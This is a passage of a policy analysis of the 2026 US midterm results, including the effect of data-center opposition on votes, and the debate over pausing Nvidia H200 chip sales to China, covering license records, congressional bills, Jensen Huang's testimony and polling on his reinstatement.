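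These reversals show that Republican politicians feared the issue, but they also make its effect on votes harder to measure. Abbott's change of position may have kept some voters who would otherwise have left, or it may have looked insincere and lost more votes than it saved.

Data centers alone are also unlikely to explain the Senate result in Texas, because the margin was so large. Talarico led by 55% to 43% with most of the vote counted, and about one in nine of his voters would have had to choose Paxton to reverse the result. Hispanic voters were one large source of the change. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about six in ten of them backed Talarico and three in ten backed Paxton, after splitting fairly evenly between Trump and Harris two years earlier. Young and Hispanic voters moved toward Democrats across the country,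 including in races where data centers were a less prominent issue, though some Hispanic voters in Texas may have cared about them.

### Prices and Trump

Most analysts of the exit poll attribute the election result to the economy and Trump's unpopularity. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and said the economic frustration that had helped elect him in 2024 was now hurting his party. About four in ten voters said they were voting to oppose Trump, and slightly fewer than two in ten to support him. The group opposing him is much larger than the 23% who called data centers crucial, and it clearly favored Democrats. Among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, 98% disapproved of Trump's presidency.

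Prices mattered to swing voters. In Data for Progress polls from September and October, 41% of them named the economy, jobs and the cost of living as what they considered most when choosing a candidate, according to Common Dreams' *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory* (2026). Three-quarters of those voters said this was because of inflation or the cost of living. Data for Progress wanted to show that economic populism wins, but a pre-election AP-NORC poll found similar priorities. About eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering living costs a high priority. Seven in ten said the same about ending the war with Iran, and about four in ten said so about new laws on AI (National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*).

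The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, concedes that a Democratic victory was predictable from this pattern, high prices and the war. Garofalo, who works for the anti-monopoly group Economic Liberties, argues that few people predicted how large the victory would be. Data centers could help explain its size, but so could any other issue, and forecasters may have underestimated how much voters disliked Trump's record.

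These explanations partly overlap with data centers. In the Hart poll, voters blamed data centers more than anything else for making energy prices worse, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump. Voters who called the cost of living crucial may have been thinking partly of electricity bills they blamed on data centers, and those who called corruption crucial may have been thinking of technology companies' donations to Trump. If so, the 23% understates how much the subject mattered.

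When opponents of data centers in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and only 10% singled out utility costs, so Climate Power's description of data centers as a proxy for anger about bills fits a minority of opponents. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI and its industry. Most opponents seem to have seen a data center as a local nuisance or an environmental threat more than as a symbol of AI, which is another reason not to treat votes about data centers as votes about AI.

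Data centers probably helped Democrats a little. The August association held up after controls, Republican strategists were worried, and several candidates quickly changed position. This evidence is consistent with an effect of a point or two on the national lead, but also with an effect close to zero. Democrats would have won the House either way, since they took 41 seats more than they needed for a majority. But in Mississippi's Senate race, which the Democrat Scott Colom eventually won, only dozens of votes separated the candidates on the morning after the election. Almost any issue that moved votes could have decided a race that close.

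## The case for and against a chip sales pause, and what Washington did

On the last day of YouGov Blue's interviews, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. But the US rule that allowed the sales was still in force in early December, and Nvidia could resume shipments under it, so the arguments for and against a pause in chip sales still matter.

### How good the H200 is

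The H200 is an old chip by American standards, but China can't yet make one as fast. The table compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. The figures come from the manufacturers, and Huawei's are from plans it published in September 2025.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China |
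|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | allowed with a license |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | about 1,000 | 1.6 to 4.0, depending on version | Chinese chip |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | allowed with a license |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 8 | banned |

On paper, one H200 does the work of about two of Huawei's chips or nearly seven H20s. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, and Nvidia now sells an even faster line, Vera Rubin. Memory bandwidth matters too, because a chip that fetches data slowly spends much of its time waiting, especially when running a finished model. Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but it has trouble making enough. It didn't plan to have a chip as fast as the H200 until late 2027.

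John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, thought Huawei was less capable than its existing chips suggested. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes his December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which responded to media reports that Trump had approved the H200 partly because Huawei was catching up. Moolenaar wrote that Huawei owed its gains to a chip illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next product would probably be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories.

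### Almost 900,000 licensed chips

The best record of what the administration licensed comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls in the House. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced on 19 November that Mast had used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the license applications of Nvidia and its rival AMD. The government normally keeps such information confidential.

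The committee counted applications to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and 11 May 2026. The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000, or about a quarter, according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), a review of the records by the conservative site RedState. The widely quoted "almost 900,000" is therefore accurate, but it includes AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia chips.

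| Buyer | Chips approved | Year the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 (half from Nvidia, half from AMD) | 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,000 | |

In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former US official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list received more than 30% of the chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 31% of the approvals, but the Pentagon added the last three in June 2026, after the period the records cover. Only Tencent, with 17% of the approvals, was on the list when Commerce made its decisions. That smaller share is less astonishing, although Commerce had known the Pentagon's view of Tencent since January 2025.

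The vetting looks weak for other reasons. The committee noted that every application described the risk of diversion as "low", which applicants have an obvious motive to write. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal complained in a letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) that some approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. Commerce replied to the committee's figures by citing its January rule, which added security requirements and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under that rule, a seller must show that exports won't reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the US has tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

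Far fewer chips reached China than Commerce had licensed. None had shipped by 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take limited deliveries but required each company to keep most of its American allowance outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

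Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters story in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips that was. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would be about 80,000, or less than a tenth of the approved total. This estimate fits Reuters' finding that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

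Reuters' sources also said in the same story that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported selling. Nvidia may not have counted chips as sold while they waited for Beijing's approval, or the estimate may be wrong. If the chips exist, there is several times as much American computing power just outside mainland China as has officially entered it.

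### The case for a pause

The poll's strongest argument for restricting sales was that they could help China's military. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren had made a legal version of this argument to the Commerce Department in December 2025, according to Meeks's office. The Export Control Reform Act commits the US to restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The two Democrats also quoted the Justice Department, which was prosecuting people for smuggling H200s and had just described the chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar case for tracking exported chips, saying in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC,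 Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that advanced AI chips were already driving events on the battlefields of Iran and Ukraine.

License records show that on 6 April Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to a Hong Kong company called New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState, citing research by The New York Times and the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, identifies its parent as Century Litong, in which Alice Huang's sister has a large stake. Century Litong runs a supercomputing center in Shanghai that it leases from China's state aerospace and defense conglomerate. The group that owns it also controls a maker of parts for radar and missile systems. None of this establishes that the chips were sold or that the family connection involved espionage, but a reviewer looking for military links would have found several.

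Even so, lawmakers' evidence is mostly about what the chips could do and who wanted to buy them. They haven't pointed to a Chinese weapon or military model that depended on a licensed H200, which is unsurprising given how few had arrived. The military argument also supports a permanent ban better than a pause, because any chips that would strengthen China's military would still do so after investigators had finished investigating Nvidia.

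The argument about computing power rests on firmer evidence. Moolenaar wrote that progress in AI depends more on a country's total computing power than on the efficiency of each chip. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 1.7 million Ascend 950s, a large addition for a country whose factories can't meet demand. After a classified briefing in April, the chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees said in a statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2026) that the controls had increased America's lead, though the public can't check what they heard.

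Chinese companies provide some of the best evidence that American chips matter to them. After the US moved in November to stop them from renting Nvidia chips abroad, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Lau was talking about rented chips, not imported H200s, but a developer who needs rented chips would usually welcome imported ones too.

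Diversion is a real problem, but a chip sales pause would do little to stop it. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that even Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that smuggling happens. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The US has never licensed Blackwell sales to China, so any they used must have been smuggled or located in other countries. Halting licensed H200 sales would have prevented neither, and it might have made smuggling more profitable. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times commentary, notes that supporters of trade with China argue that smuggling proves existing controls are failing to stop some chips, but doesn't prove that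 tighter ones would work.

### The case against a pause

YouGov Blue's respondents could object to the pause on the grounds that it would cost an American company billions before anyone had proved wrongdoing. When the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, for example, the company wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock because nobody outside China wanted a chip weakened for the Chinese market (Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025)).

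A pause in November 2026 would have hurt Nvidia much less. The $2.4 billion in Chinese sales was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and the company made a profit of $65.3 billion in the same three months. The poll's "billions" was accurate, but a respondent could easily have imagined a more serious loss. The US government would also have lost some money. It collects a 25% tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China. On $2.4 billion of sales, that would come to about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full price. Wyden and Neal regard the arrangement as an unconstitutional tax on exports, so they probably would not have objected to losing that revenue.

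Huang usually gives a different reason for selling to China, one that the poll's pause question left out. In his written testimony for the Senate hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argues that America benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, as long as American customers get the best chips first. On an earnings call in 2025, he said more bluntly that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Trump gave a similar reason for approving the H200, saying that it would reduce demand for Chinese chips (Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025).

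The argument has some merit. Developers write software for the chips they have, and a company that has built everything around Nvidia's tools would find it expensive to switch to Huawei's. More customers would also give Huawei more money and more chances to find and fix problems. But the argument only works if China agrees to depend on American chips, and it mostly hasn't. Beijing restricted H200 purchases while the US was licensing the sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips and limiting foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improved.

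Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, concluded in January that China would build its own chip industry whatever the US did, so selling it chips would only help Chinese AI developers during the years that took. Anthropic competes with those developers, but Beijing's actions since then have supported at least his prediction that China would build its own industry.

But Beijing's restrictions weaken both sides' arguments about the H200. If China accepts few of the chips, they can't do much to keep it dependent on Nvidia, but they can't give its developers an enormous boost either. The disagreement matters most if Beijing changes its mind and admits the chips waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese developers would then benefit immediately, while any benefit to the US from Chinese dependence would take years to appear and last only until Huawei caught up.

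The objection about proof is stronger than the one about money. As of early December, nobody had shown that Nvidia broke the law, and the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than two years, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. A pause that lasts as long as an investigation could become a long-term ban without a vote.

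A company has no right to an export license. The government can refuse one without proving a crime, on the grounds that it doesn't know enough about where the chips are going. A pause limited to a few months, with a requirement to publish what investigators found, would probably satisfy most people who care about due process. It would also make sense to include AMD. The poll asked about Nvidia's sales, and pausing only those would have left AMD free to supply Tencent with the 75,000 chips that Commerce had approved.

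The poll didn't mention another argument against a pause, that China can retaliate. Beijing had banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and ammunition. It had suspended that ban until 27 November, and a wider trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*. A pause on H200 sales might have bothered Beijing less than that rule, since Beijing was blocking most of those chips itself.

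A short pause on licensed sales would probably have few drawbacks and only modest benefits. The benefits would be much larger if Chinese companies were receiving all the chips that Commerce had approved for them.

### What a pause would have changed

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Many people connected it with the scandal, but Nvidia may instead have been winding down an ageing product that its largest remaining market wouldn't accept. Kress also told CNBC that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 anywhere, according to the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* (in Russian). Jacob Feldgoise,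 a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused deliveries before the halt.

Nvidia had already taken the sales out of its forecast, so a government pause would have had almost no immediate effect on the company. But it would have turned the company's choice into a legal obligation, stopped Commerce from issuing new licenses and, if it covered AMD, kept a competitor from taking the orders.

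The legal obligation would have had some value, because companies change their minds. On the same call, Nvidia's board chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it reinstated him six days later.

Searches in early December found no sign that Nvidia had resumed H200 shipments after Huang's return. Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* quotes a written statement in which the company confirmed the halt when the House committee published the license records. On 4 December, Bloomberg was still describing the sales as stopped. Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China, presumably meaning from AI data centers, since Kress had said that the company also sells chips there for games, cars and workstations. Huang still defended selling to China within national security limits, so the halt doesn't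 seem to reflect a change of principle.

### The November rule and the defense bill

The administration's most important step in November concerned chips outside China. A Chinese developer can rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and train a model on them over the internet. The license requirement for China doesn't apply because the chips never enter the country. The Biden administration had tried to require licenses almost worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. After that, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced AI chips without a license.

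Commerce issued a replacement on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*). A week later, on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, Commerce put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist.

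The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue over the next year. A year of H200 sales to China at the autumn rate would have brought in less than $10 billion. If the Jefferies estimate is anywhere near right, the rule affects several times as many chips as the pause in the poll would have. Kress said that other customers were waiting for the chips and that total revenue wouldn't suffer, which seems plausible while demand exceeds supply.

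Congress was meanwhile preparing to put limits into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed before the final text. All three were familiar from the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but some of the details had changed:

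- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The version that a House committee approved in January had a two-year ban.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way of tracking exported AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks.
- The MATCH Act would have the US negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply its own controls abroad. Foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China if they got US permission, which earlier wording would have forbidden.

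None of these is the pause that YouGov Blue asked about. The ban covers chips that Trump already says he doesn't want China to have, which are a generation newer than the H200. The AI OVERWATCH Act would still matter for the H200, because it would let Congress block licenses as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill in January. Its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) says the bill would also write the H200 rule's main security requirements into law. A future president would then find it harder to drop them.

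The politics had changed a lot in a year. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese companies in buying AI chips. Its sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks, reminded Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Now the company was signalling that it could support some limits on exports to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

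Nvidia also announced that it had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and set up a board committee on national security and export controls. On 30 November it said that foreign companies that rent out AI computing power would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking chip locations. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously argued that tracking chips might not be technically possible. The software could make smuggling harder, but its value will depend on whether smugglers can disable it and whether US officials can check the data.

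### Huang before Congress

The ten advocacy groups that wrote to Democratic leaders on 13 November asked for public hearings within the first 30 days of the new Congress, with sworn testimony from Huang, Lutnick and Kessler. They also wanted subpoenas if Nvidia or the administration refused to cooperate, Common Dreams reported. Republicans, who still ran the committees, acted before the new Congress began in January.

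House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs panel, said Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Mast criticised Huang for repeatedly saying that he didn't know or couldn't remember. Meeks also raised deleted messages, including some exchanged with Trump, and Nvidia's ballroom donation. Huang said the White House had requested the donation.

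At the public hearing on 3 December, which lasted more than three hours, senators concentrated on a November 2025 interview in which Huang had said that Nvidia found "no diversion" of its chips. Warren asked whether that had been true. Huang answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang also said that Nvidia's general counsel had decided in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, and that he himself learned of the decision only "sometime later". His memory could matter legally, because export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as a form of knowledge.

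Trump's position was less firm than his earlier support for Huang suggested. In a New York Times interview that IBTimes UK summarises, he said he knew "very little" about the intelligence on Alice Huang and could "very easily change my mind". He also called for a "strong, tough and concise" investigation and said Huang should keep the job if it found nothing significant.

Lutnick was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee authorised a subpoena in case he didn't come, but he said he would. His testimony may reveal more about the licenses than Huang's did, because his department approved them and halted its investigation of Megaspeed. Common Dreams reports that the watchdog group American Oversight has asked six federal agencies for their officials' communications with Nvidia executives. Democrats will have subpoena power in both chambers from January.

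Searches in early December found no member of Congress who had cited the Demand Progress poll. In her opening statement, published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren said that Americans had "spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action" on AI but didn't mention a survey. The timing also makes it unlikely that the poll had much influence. House committees had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January and the Chip Security Act in March, and Commerce issued its rule a week before Demand Progress Education Fund published any results. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) attribute the new push in Congress to the scandal.

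### Opinion on Huang's return

More people opposed than supported Trump's involvement in Huang getting his job back. YouGov found 60% against and 19% for, and Rasmussen Reports found 48% against and 32% for.

About 21% took neither side in each poll, so the difference between the polls comes from people who had an opinion. Of those people, 24% backed Trump's role in the YouGov poll and 40% did in the Rasmussen poll. Rasmussen's headline called voters "divided", which understates opponents' 16-point lead.

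YouGov also found that Americans were about twice as likely to call the reinstatement a bad idea as a good one. People who disapproved of Trump's involvement outnumbered those who approved by about three to one. Some people apparently didn't mind Huang running Nvidia again but objected to a president arranging it. Both pollsters finished before the Senate hearing, so their results don't include reactions to Huang's public testimony.
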